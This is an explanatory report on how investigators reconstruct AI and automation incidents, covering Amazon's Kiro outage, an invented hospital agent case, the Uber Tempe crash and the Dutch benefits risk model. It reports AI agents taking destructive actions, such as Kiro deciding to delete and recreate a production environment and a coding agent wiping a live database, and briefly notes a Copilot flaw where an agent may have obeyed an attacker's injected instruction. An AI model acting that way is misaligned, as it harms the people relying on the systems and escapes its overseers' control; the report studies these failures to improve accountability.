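# Post-incident analysis of AI governance failures: how investigators establish what happened

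## What a post-incident analysis has to establish

A post-incident analysis has to establish what happened in an incident, why it happened and what would prevent a repeat. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, came close to causing it, or acted outside its set limits. The analysis produces a factual record made up of findings, which are statements of fact or cause that an investigator presents as supported by the evidence. For each finding, the investigator cites evidence that other people can examine or at least identify. Some findings concern faults in the AI system itself, and others concern governance failures, which are failures in the decisions, rules, oversight or disclosure around the system.

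In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four sources, reported that Amazon's own AI tools had caused at least two outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business. According to GeekWire's summary of the sources' account, engineers let Kiro, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks in many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line), make changes to an AWS system in mid-December 2025. Kiro's plan was to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. Amazon publicly attributed the outage to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and not to AI. It said the outage affected a single service, which customers use to track their cloud bills, in one of 39 regions. It called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false".

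This looks like one disagreement. It is really four.

To establish what happened, investigators have to determine which systems failed, for how long, and what Kiro did to them. The two sides disagree less about this than their tone suggests. Amazon confirmed the December outage, although a spokesperson called it brief when Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh of Reuters asked about it, and the company's public statement did not address the deletion. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon. The dispute over whether there were two outages is therefore at least partly about what counts as part of AWS.

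What caused an outage and who deserves blame for it are separate questions. The phrase "user error" confuses them because it assigns fault to a person while sounding like an explanation. Amazon confused them more plainly in March 2026, when it rebutted reports about outages on its shopping site. It wrote that only one of those incidents involved AI tools, and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". Yet by Amazon's own account, an engineer in that incident had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If the engineer should have known better, that would affect who deserves blame, but the bad advice would still be one of the causes.

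Finally, the analysis has to establish what should change. After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which serve customers. The new rule is a good lead, but it doesn't prove that the lack of one contributed to the outage, because a company can add a safeguard out of caution.

### The steps of a reconstruction

An investigator has to preserve the evidence first, because companies routinely delete AI logs to save storage and protect privacy. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the companies would store nothing unless the law required it. Investigators also need more than technical logs.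 Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, ask organisations to preserve the organisational context too: documented safeguards, changes in design decisions, oversight structures, and approval and escalation routes. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, warn that without such records an insurer must judge a claim on "little more than the policyholder's own narrative".

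Investigators next establish the timeline. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Analysis checklists* (2020) prompts its investigators to list ordinary milestones as well as failures, and to mark the decision points, where someone acted and had other options. They also look for expected events that are missing and for intervals that seem too long or too short. Investigators should label how certain each time is. Sidhu and colleagues describe one scheme in which the reporter marks each date as known, estimated or unknown. A duration such as "13 hours" also needs a definition, since an incident might end when someone repairs the system or when the harm stops.

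With the timeline in place, the investigator marks the gaps and conflicts. The ATSB recommends an evidence matrix, which compares what each source provides on a topic. Tracing every source to its origin helps, because ten articles that rest on the same four anonymous people are one source. Copying can also introduce errors. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, describes Kiro as making "unauthorized changes", but the Financial Times's sources had said that engineers allowed the changes.

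The investigator proposes possible causes only after this, and it helps to propose many. One of the ATSB's prompts is to consider what the other parties believe the causes were. For each proposed cause, investigators ask what they would expect to find if it were real and what evidence counts against it. They can therefore consider a party's theory without treating it as a finding.

Each candidate then faces the counterfactual test: would the incident have happened without it? In ordinary use a contributing factor is a condition that made the incident more likely or more severe without being enough to cause it alone. The ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* gives a stricter definition. A factor contributed if, without it,

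- the occurrence would probably not have happened, or
- the harm would probably not have happened or been as serious, or
- another contributing factor would probably not have existed.

The last clause lets an investigator work back from a technical fault to the decision that made it possible. "Probably" means at least 66% likely, which is a stricter standard than the balance of probabilities used in civil courts but less strict than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Investigators check separately that the condition existed and that it had an influence.

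Amazon told the Financial Times, as Gizmodo relayed, that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", and said publicly that the same problem "could occur with any developer tool". No doubt it could, but the test is what would probably have happened without Kiro. If an engineer working by hand with the same permissions would probably not have deleted and rebuilt that environment, then the use of Kiro contributed. The misconfigured permissions may well have contributed too. An incident can have several contributing factors, so nobody has to choose between "user error" and "AI". The public evidence does not settle whether Kiro contributed. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, an Amazon spokesperson said that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts. Either someone changed that default, someone approved the action, or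 the default failed, and a settings log would probably show which.

A factor may belong in the report even if investigators can't show that it contributed to the incident, because that doesn't prove it played no part. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) lists "other factors that increased risk", including some where the evidence was too weak to decide whether they contributed.

Parties dispute the method as well as the facts. At the inquest into a 2005 aircraft crash in Queensland, lawyers for CASA, the Australian aviation regulator, alleged that the ATSB's method was unintentionally biased towards organisational influences. The coroner rejected the allegation, Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reports, but questioned the 66% threshold for judgements about human behaviour. No threshold is uniquely correct, but an investigator can at least set one before knowing whom it will favour.

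The final step is to look for the decisions behind the technical fault. In the Amazon case, The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays that the AI tools had operator-level permissions and that no rule required peer review. The analysis should establish who made those decisions and on what advice. Trout and colleagues similarly ask whether the organisation used the system for something its designers never intended, whether it ignored warnings from testing, and whether a human could have stepped in. They hold that these questions matter as much as the technical analysis.

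### An invented example

In an invented case, a hospital uses an AI agent from an outside supplier to tidy its appointment list. On Wednesday morning, patients arrive for appointments that no longer exist.

| Time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Tue 16:52 | Administrator's account switches the agent from "ask before each change" to "ask once per batch" | Settings log |
| 17:05 | Administrator's account sends the instruction: remove duplicate bookings for the rest of this week | Transcript |
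| 17:09:10 | Agent reports 412 duplicates and asks for approval | Transcript |
| 17:09:48 | Administrator's account approves the batch | Approval log |
| 17:10–17:14 | Agent cancels 412 bookings | Booking database |
| 17:14–08:20 | No entries | None |
| Wed 08:20 | Receptionist reports a patient without a booking | Help-desk ticket |

(A transcript is the stored record of an agent's reasoning, its actions and the results it received.)

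The hospital says the agent cancelled genuine appointments without permission. The supplier says hospital staff approved every cancellation and that all of the bookings were duplicates. The approval log disproves the hospital's claim about permission, because it shows that someone using the administrator's account approved the batch. A backup of the database disproves the supplier's claim about duplicates. Of the 412 bookings, 371 were true duplicates, but 41 belonged to patients who had two appointments on the same day in different departments. The two sides still dispute whether the approval screen showed the departments. Nobody kept a copy of the screen, and the supplier has since redesigned it, so the analysis should record the answer as unknown.

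The transcript shows that the agent matched bookings by name and date and ignored the department. Had it compared departments, the 41 appointments would have survived, so this factor passes the test for a cause. The change of setting is harder to judge. Under the old setting, the administrator would have faced 412 separate questions and might have noticed the mistake or clicked through them all. An investigator who is less than 66% confident that the old setting would have saved the appointments should record the change as a factor that increased risk. Logs of the agent's behaviour would not reveal why the setting was changed, but the investigator then finds emails in which the supplier recommended batch approval for clearing backlogs and a hospital manager agreed without a trial.

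### Causes and evidence when the system is an AI agent

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of incidents involving AI agents into three groups. They adapt this framework from the study of human error in fields such as aviation.

System factors stay the same wherever people use the agent. They are the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the code that connects the model to users and tools (the scaffolding). Contextual factors are specific to one occasion, and include an unclear task, a tool with excessive access, or false information on a web page. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. Investigators use this term to generate hypotheses, without implying that the agent has a human-like mind.

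In the hospital case, overlooking the department was an error of observation. The vague word "duplicate" was a contextual factor, and a system prompt that failed to define the word would be a system factor. Each suggests a different repair. The framework also helps with Amazon's March incident, in which an AI tool drew a wrong conclusion from an outdated wiki. Writing out that sequence makes it hard to maintain that the incident was "unrelated to AI".

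Investigators need three kinds of information to test such hypotheses. Activity logs hold the prompts, the outside content the agent read, its reasoning traces and its actions. System documentation and access include the exact version, the log of recent changes and, in serious cases, the model itself, so that investigators can rerun the incident. Tool information covers what each tool could do, what state it was in and what errors it returned. Ezell and colleagues propose that the incident report include a selection of this information, with sensitive material removed before release, and that developers keep the rest for investigators who ask.

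Outsiders can seldom establish why an agent acted as it did. Ezell and colleagues tried their framework on a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could expose confidential data. They could suggest a possible factor in each of the framework's three domains from public notices, but could not tell whether the agent had mistaken an attacker's instruction for a user's or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. Reasoning traces might help, though an agent's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action. The framework also has no separate category for management decisions, which limits its use in analysing governance failures. Trout and colleagues adopt the three domains and add organisational decisions as a separate line of inquiry, which seems right.

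### Hindsight and the single root cause

The counterfactual test makes analysts prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. The United Nations' nuclear agency, the IAEA, calls counterfactual reasoning essential but "easily biased", and warns that analysts dwell on what people did not do. This focus favours explanations about broken rules and draws attention away from what people did.

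In the hospital case, spending 38 seconds on 412 bookings may have seemed reasonable to the administrator if they had already approved eleven batches that month and all eleven had been correct. The ATSB's checklists cover why an action made sense to the person at the time and whether others in the same position would have done the same. Similar care is needed with the claim by a senior AWS employee, who told the Financial Times that the outages were "entirely foreseeable". They may have been, but a written warning from before December would be much better evidence of that than a remark from after it.

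Searching for a single root cause can also lead investigators to overlook other causes. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, describes how an AI coding agent deleted the engineer Alexey Grigorev's live website and years of course data. Nolan gives the root cause as a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev himself puts more weight on his decision to let the agent make and execute the changes from end to end, which removed the checks that should have stopped the deletion. Both conditions plausibly pass the counterfactual test, so an investigator who stops at the laptop mistake will leave the missing checks unaddressed.

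A chain of causes has no natural end, so investigators have to choose where to stop. That choice is rarely neutral, because each party prefers to stop at a cause for which someone else is responsible. According to the US Department of Energy's *Causal Analysis* (2024), human action usually triggers incidents. If so, investigators can nearly always cite "user error", but that explanation will nearly always be incomplete. The department's standard tells analysts to identify all the causes, individual and organisational. Safety specialists who practise systems analysis go further and study how people, equipment and organisations interact. In *The imperfections of accident analysis*, Hollnagel and Macleod doubt that any method can remove the problem of where to stop, because they regard finding a cause as more a social process than a logical one. Their doubt is a good reason to publish the evidence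 and the test along with the conclusion, but some accounts are still better than others.

### Who investigates, and what to ask of them

Seven kinds of investigator appear in AI cases:

- The company itself holds the logs and the expertise, and has the most to lose.
- A law firm that the company hires can question staff, but works for a client.
- Invited researchers bring outside judgement to whatever the company agrees to show them.
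- A regulator can often demand records, under reporting laws or licensing rules, within its remit.
- A court can compel evidence, but only to decide the claims before it.
- A public inquiry, which a government or parliament sets up, can examine officials as well as companies.
- A safety board investigates to prevent a repeat and leaves blame to others.

Investigators differ in their compulsory powers, the legal authority to demand documents, data or testimony. They also differ in independence, meaning how little control the investigated party has over their selection, pay, scope and reports. Incentives also matter. Trout and colleagues warn that fear of liability leads organisations to hide forensic findings that might become evidence of negligence.

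Six questions bring out these differences in any given case:

1. Who chose the investigator and set the scope, meaning the questions, dates and systems open to examination?
2. What evidence could the investigator obtain?
3. Who could edit the report?
4. What did the public get to read?
5. Which disputed facts did the investigation settle?
6. What changed afterwards?

Amazon investigated the December outage itself, with access to its own records and control over the text. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Control over the text matters. Before the March meeting about the shopping site, an internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and Nolan relays a CNBC report that the reference was gone before the meeting. For the December outage, the public has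 only the company's rebuttal and a newspaper report based on four unnamed people. It remains unclear whether Kiro's involvement caused the outage or was a coincidence. AWS engineers now need a colleague's review before working on production systems.

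## The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, 2018: a safety board investigates a self-driving car

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own automated driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

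Amazon investigated its own outage, but the Tempe crash went to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that examines transport accidents in the United States. The investigation took 20 months, and the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contradicts most of what the public heard in the first week.

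### The first accounts

The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the San Francisco Chronicle that Uber was probably not at fault. She had concluded from the car's video that the collision would have been difficult to avoid because Herzberg "came from the shadows" (Jenkins, 2018, *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault for Its Self-Driving Car*). Scientific American's *Uber Self-Driving Car Fatality Reveals the Technology's Blind Spots* reported her statement that the car was going 38 mph in a 35 mph zone, and added that its sensors had apparently missed Herzberg. Police then released the dashcam video, which shows Herzberg emerging from darkness about two seconds before the impact.

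The speed limit was in fact 45 mph. Ten seconds before the crash, the car had begun to accelerate from 35 mph because the limit had risen, which may explain the mistake. The sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. NTSB investigators who stood on the street at the same hour found visibility "considerably greater" than the video suggests.

Four nights after the crash, police staged a re-enactment. An officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague in dark clothing, holding a bicycle, from 637 feet away. This is limited evidence of what a driver could have seen that night, because the officer was driving slowly and knew what to look for. Marc Green, a human-factors specialist, calls the test "logically misguided" in *Death By Uber Part 2*, his critique of the police report. But the NTSB did a separate sight-line analysis and found that nothing blocked the view from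 the driver's seat when Herzberg was 350 feet ahead. The police eventually concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash, which is hard to reconcile with their chief's first remarks.

The evidence also cast doubt on Vasquez's account. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, she said that she had been monitoring the self-driving system's interface and that neither of her phones was in use. The log of that interface, a tablet on the dashboard, showed that she had not touched it in the last 19 minutes before the crash. Records that police obtained from streaming companies showed her account playing a television programme from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. No camera captured the phone's screen, but an inward-facing camera recorded her putting a phone low in the centre console before the trip, and then looking towards that spot for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads.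 Vasquez disputed that she was watching the programme. The NTSB's inference that the phone distracted her is still strong, because it draws on records from both Uber and companies that had no stake in the crash.

### The last six seconds

Investigators reconstructed the approach from a playback of the car's sensor data.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How Uber's system classified Herzberg | Response |
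|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | Not yet detected | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object, stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | System plans to steer around her |
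| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | One-second pause begins |
| About 1 | – | Bicycle | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Pause ends, alarm sounds, gentle slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The slight loss of speed before the alarm had nothing to do with Herzberg. The car was preparing for a right turn.

The changing labels mattered because each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's previous positions and had to predict a path from the new label alone. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It could have predicted that Herzberg would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did. Yet operators regularly encountered people crossing mid-block, and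 Uber trained them for it.

Uber added the pause deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When the system detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. The operator got no warning of this. After that second, the system would brake hard only if braking at no more than 0.71 g could prevent the collision entirely. Police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. Uber did not design the system to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

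The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's setup switched both off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes had no way to choose between competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, and its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

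Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which the factory system was supposed to protect pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy, and an ordinary XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. After the crash, Uber resolved the incompatibility between the two systems by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which braking command should take priority.

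Uber supplied most of the data behind this reconstruction. The NTSB checked the speed and motion figures against the Volvo's own recorders, and they agreed. It had no second source for the object classifications because Volvo's detection system was off. Nobody has shown that Uber withheld anything, but after a Cruise robotaxi crash in 2023, the main dispute was over what Cruise had disclosed to regulators.

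### How the NTSB investigates

The NTSB can subpoena documents and witnesses, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena. The board issues findings and recommendations, but it cannot fine a company, withdraw a permit or order a change.

NTSB investigators rarely know a company's technology as well as the company does, so under its party system the board invites organisations whose products or activities were involved in an accident to contribute technical staff. In Tempe the parties were Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, two Volvo companies and the Arizona Department of Transportation. Party staff help to collect and check facts under an NTSB investigator. A party may also submit proposed findings, but NTSB staff draft the analysis without the parties, and the board's members vote on the final report. Lawyers and insurers cannot serve as party representatives. A party that publishes investigative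 information without permission can lose its place, as Tesla did in April 2018 during the investigation of a different crash.

This arrangement gives investigators access to engineers who can explain a proprietary log. It also lets the investigated company see the facts early and argue about them. In Tempe, the company and the state agency that the NTSB went on to criticise were parties, so they could help assemble the evidence. Neither Vasquez nor Herzberg's family was a party, and Vasquez, the individual the NTSB criticised most directly, could only answer questions.

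The public docket, an online file where the NTSB publishes the evidence separately from its conclusions, offsets some of this. For Tempe it includes the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a 16-page factual document from the group that studied the driving system, along with reports on operations, the vehicle and the video. KPBS (2019) reported on the NTSB's material 12 days before the board met on 19 November 2019 to decide the cause. Outsiders can use the docket to check and dispute the NTSB's reasoning.

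By regulation, NTSB investigations are fact-finding proceedings with "no adverse parties", and they do not determine anyone's rights or liabilities. A federal statute bars litigants from using any part of an NTSB report on an accident in a civil suit for damages arising from it. The aim is to let the NTSB state causes plainly without making one side's case in court. But under the NTSB's rules, litigants can still use the investigators' factual reports, and investigators can testify about what they observed, though they cannot give opinions about the cause. The statute does not mention criminal trials. Several proposals for a standing AI investigator borrow from this model.

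### The probable cause

The NTSB ends an investigation with a statement of probable cause. In this case, the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip.

The board then listed contributing factors, three of which it assigned to Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and no adequate measures against automation complacency, the loss of vigilance when people supervise a machine that seldom fails. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The remaining factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

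The evidence against Uber was extensive. Its self-driving group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. In autumn 2017 it went from two operators per car to one, which let it put more cars on the road. It had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom reviewed the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked Vasquez's. Uber did have some warning of the problem, because its occasional reviews between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. It sacked nine and retrained the other nine. These records date from before the crash, so the evidence is not a product of hindsight.

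A laboratory found methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood at a level that strongly suggested impairment. Nobody tested Vasquez, although Uber's policy required a test after a crash. The NTSB ruled out impairment in her case because a police officer with specialist training examined her at the scene and saw no grounds for testing. The officer's examination is reasonable evidence, but much weaker than a blood test.

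### Who decided what

Calling something a "safety culture" problem does not identify who made which decision. Safety researchers have developed methods for identifying this, and two of them apply directly to this case.

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen developed AcciMap, in which the analyst arranges decisions and conditions in rows, from government at the top to equipment at the bottom, and draws arrows to show which influenced which. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed CAST (Causal Analysis using Systems Theory), which treats an accident as a failure of control. The analyst maps the bodies that were supposed to keep an activity safe and asks what each should have required of the level below, what information it received in return, and why its decisions made sense at the time.

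*Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, 2019) applied both methods and six others to the Tempe crash. Stanton and two other human-factors experts preferred AcciMap, mainly because it covers every level and is easy to use. The paper was published eight months before the NTSB's final report, and some of its boxes wrongly describe the street as unlit and Volvo's braking as disabled simply to avoid a jerky ride. It also treats eight-hour shifts as an influence, although Vasquez had been driving for only about 45 minutes and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. The table below also uses levels but takes its facts from the NTSB.

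| Level | Decision or omission |
|---|---|
| Federal road-safety regulator (NHTSA) | Left developers' safety self-assessments voluntary and did not evaluate them |
| State of Arizona | Required no application or safety plan for tests with an operator aboard |
| Volvo | Enabled Uber to have the factory braking switch off |
| Uber's managers | Removed the second operator and seldom checked the video |
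| Uber's engineers | Added the one-second pause and did not allow for mid-block crossing |
| City of Tempe | Built a brick path on the central reservation that looked like a walkway, beside signs forbidding people to cross |
| Operator | Looked away from the road for five of the last six seconds |
| Pedestrian | Crossed in front of an approaching car, 380 feet from a crosswalk |

Stanton also traces how the testing came to Arizona. Uber had wanted to test in California without permits, arguing that a driver was present. California's regulators disagreed and revoked its cars' registrations, and Arizona's governor then encouraged the company to come. The governor's decision, at the top of the map, helped remove an outside check on the decisions further down.

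Stanton's CAST analysis attributed the accident mainly to failures of control rather than feedback. The NTSB's later evidence suggests that feedback failures were at least as important. Uber could have checked how its operators behaved but mostly didn't. Arizona had no process for finding out how Uber was managing the risk, and NHTSA published no assessment of the few safety reports it received.

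A map of this kind shows who made a decision but not how much the decision mattered. Investigators still need the counterfactual test for that, and its results differ by level. There is good evidence that disabling Volvo's braking mattered, because two organisations tested its effect. The evidence against Arizona's light oversight is weaker. Even Pennsylvania's guidance, written after the crash and partly in response to it, lets a company test above 25 mph with one operator if the operator has had enhanced training. Uber might have met that rule and still had one distracted person in the car. By the ATSB's 66% standard, Arizona's oversight looks more like a factor that increased risk than one that contributed to this death.

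Uber itself made many of the changes that followed. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second pause and installed cameras that alert a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It tested only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at 25 mph or less. The NTSB had less success with governments. When it adopted its report, another developer could still have tested in Arizona exactly as Uber had. The NTSB recommended that Arizona review applications before allowing tests, and that NHTSA make the self-assessments compulsory and evaluate them. The Department of Transportation must respond to such recommendations within 90 days but doesn't have to accept them; NHTSA (2020) replied after 86 days.

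### Blame, and the criticism of the NTSB

Prosecutors worked separately from the NTSB, but the two inquiries shared evidence. NTSB investigators attended the police re-enactment and used the streaming records that police had collected. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, who had taken the case because the local prosecutor had a conflict of interest, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death. In *Death By Uber 1*, Green contrasts the charge against Vasquez with Uber's escape from all liability.

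The prosecutor decided not to charge Uber eight months before the NTSB published its findings about the company's management, and so did not have the final report to consider. Those findings might not have changed the decision, since poor oversight is not automatically a crime.

In *Death By Uber 4*, Green also objects to the NTSB's finding of probable cause. He agrees with the NTSB that a person who has completed the same uneventful circuit more than 70 times will inevitably lose vigilance. But he finds it inexplicable that the NTSB then named that person as the cause and the company that designed the job as only a contributor. He adds that a term like "automation complacency" implies that the fault lies in the operator's mind.

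However, Vasquez did more than drift off. On the first lap that evening she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, and she knew the company forbade phones. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. Green reasonably doubts that figures for ordinary drivers apply to people supervising automation, but someone not looking at a phone would surely have had a better chance.

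That justifies calling her inattention a cause, but not the only probable cause. The NTSB itself wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation, and concluded that her distraction was a typical effect of it. If so, another operator might well have failed in the same way. Leaving Volvo's braking on would probably have prevented the death or made the impact far less severe, whoever was in the seat. Yet the NTSB found only that switching it off "increased the risks" of testing, and did not mention it in the probable cause statement.

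Under its own conventions, the NTSB could have named Uber's decision to rely on a single, largely unsupervised operator as part of the probable cause. Earlier in 2019, it had included the design of Tesla's Autopilot, alongside the driver's inattention, in the probable cause of a crash in Culver City, California. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, came close to doing the same for Uber in a separate statement. He applied the phrase "Automation complacency!" first to Vasquez, the operator, and then to Uber's managers, who had removed the second person from the car because everything was going so well.

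## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: parliament, regulator and researchers examine a risk-scoring system

Investigators in the Netherlands had to explain how a government department drove tens of thousands of families into debt over more than a decade, and how far an algorithm was responsible. This was a broader task than in Tempe, where investigators had to explain one death and the six seconds before it.

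Dutch parents can claim a benefit towards the cost of registered childcare, and about 583,000 households were receiving it in 2020. Toeslagen, then the benefits department of the tax authority, paid the money in advance and checked many claims afterwards. It treated thousands of parents who had made paperwork mistakes as fraudsters. In a written statement, *Schriftelijke verklaring van J.J.M. Uijlenbroek* (2020), Jaap Uijlenbroek, who ran the tax authority from 2017 to 2020, acknowledged that some parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros and that this had pushed families into poverty.

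### The rules and the model

The Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, a Dutch parliamentary committee, singled out three of Toeslagen's practices in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020).

Under the "all-or-nothing" rule, a parent who had missed a signature, or paid only part of their own share of the childcare bill, had to repay the whole year's benefit. Most parents had already spent the money on childcare. Because parents on low incomes received a higher benefit, the poorest generally faced the largest debts.

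Toeslagen also labelled parents as having acted with "intent or gross negligence". The label barred them from a payment plan based on what they could afford, so they had to repay the debt in 24 equal monthly instalments or risk losing a car or a home. Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received the label from 2012 to 2019. The government later reviewed a sample of these labels and judged 94% of them unjustified by current standards.

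Finally, if a fraud team known as CAF suspected a childcare provider, Toeslagen could stop the benefits of all the provider's customers before looking at any of them individually. In 2014, it did this to 232 families who used the same childminding agency, in a case known as CAF 11. Investigators found no fraud at the agency. Senior officials described this group approach as "80% wrong, 20% right", but had no figures to support the ratio.

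In April 2013 Toeslagen began using the risk classification model in addition to these practices. That year the press revealed that a Bulgarian gang had been collecting Dutch benefits through false addresses, and the government promised more checks before payment. Toeslagen received €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it saved the same amount every year.

*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives the fullest description of the model. Toeslagen trained the model on past applications that staff had found to be correct or incorrect. Each month the model compared new applications, and changes to existing ones, with those examples. It used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery and whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.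 Each indicator added to or subtracted from a total, which gave a risk score between 0 and 1.

Staff then checked the applications with the highest scores. One employee told the regulator that they checked the top 100, but Toeslagen, the benefits agency, had said elsewhere that they checked every application scoring above 0.8, plus those with the next-highest scores. The second description fits the totals better. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), Toeslagen's study of its own manual checks, reports about 26,000 childcare selections over the model's 80 months of use, or roughly 325 a month. The model also selected about 67,000 applications for rent benefit.

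A member of staff, not the model, decided who was entitled to what, but could not see why the model had selected the case. New applicants waited for their money while staff reviewed their cases. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of cases, which could mean that the model was good at finding errors, that staff applied unforgiving rules, or both.

### What the data protection authority could see

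The regulator needed its compulsory powers because the tax authority did not at first answer its questions accurately. In July 2017, after a tip-off, the regulator asked the tax authority about nationality. The authority replied that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. Yet a childminding agency in Eindhoven had discovered in 2016 that the authority was listing parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet, according to Nextens, a tax publisher relaying reports by RTL Nieuws and Trouw. In April 2019 the director of Toeslagen conceded that the first claim had been wrong and the second incomplete.

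The regulator visited Toeslagen twice, questioned staff, inspected its systems and made four written demands for information. An internal note from the Ministerie van Financiën, *Reactie op verzoek om inlichtingen inzake onderzoek Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens naar Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2019), shows that the regulator set a deadline with one of these demands after Toeslagen was slow to answer an earlier request.

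The best evidence about the model was a set of eight scorecards, which listed its indicators and their weights. They showed that the model used Dutch citizenship as an indicator from at least March 2016 until October 2018. The tax authority said this began in 2013, but it had not documented the earlier training, so the regulator limited its finding to the period it could prove.

The model gave applicants a higher risk score for not being Dutch, which the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found unlawful and discriminatory. Nationality had some relevance, because foreign applicants had to be living in the country lawfully, but the regulator pointed out that Toeslagen could have tested for lawful residence directly. Toeslagen eventually removed the nationality indicator because it no longer improved the predictions.

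The regulator also found discrimination unrelated to the model. In 2014, after a tip about false tax deductions by 120 to 150 people, Toeslagen pulled the records of all 6,047 people with Ghanaian nationality who had claimed childcare benefit. Toeslagen had also ordered monthly counts of applicants by nationality, but the regulator could not establish whether these were made every month because an employee had deleted the results, citing privacy law.

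The regulator's remit was data protection, so it did not trace what happened to parents after staff checked their applications. Three weeks before the regulator published its report, the tax authority disclosed another use of nationality data. The regulator chose to publish on time rather than investigate it.

### Ministers under oath

Parliament asked its committee what ministers and top officials had known about the fraud policy from 2013 to November 2019, and why they had let it continue. The committee's terms of reference excluded risk profiles that used nationality, the conduct of junior officials and parliament's own role. Its report, *Ongekend onrecht*, is therefore strong evidence about the policy but not about the model, which it describes in two paragraphs.

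The committee could demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and it held public hearings from 16 to 26 November 2020. Dutch law makes lying to such a committee a crime, but generally prevents courts from using the testimony as evidence in other cases.

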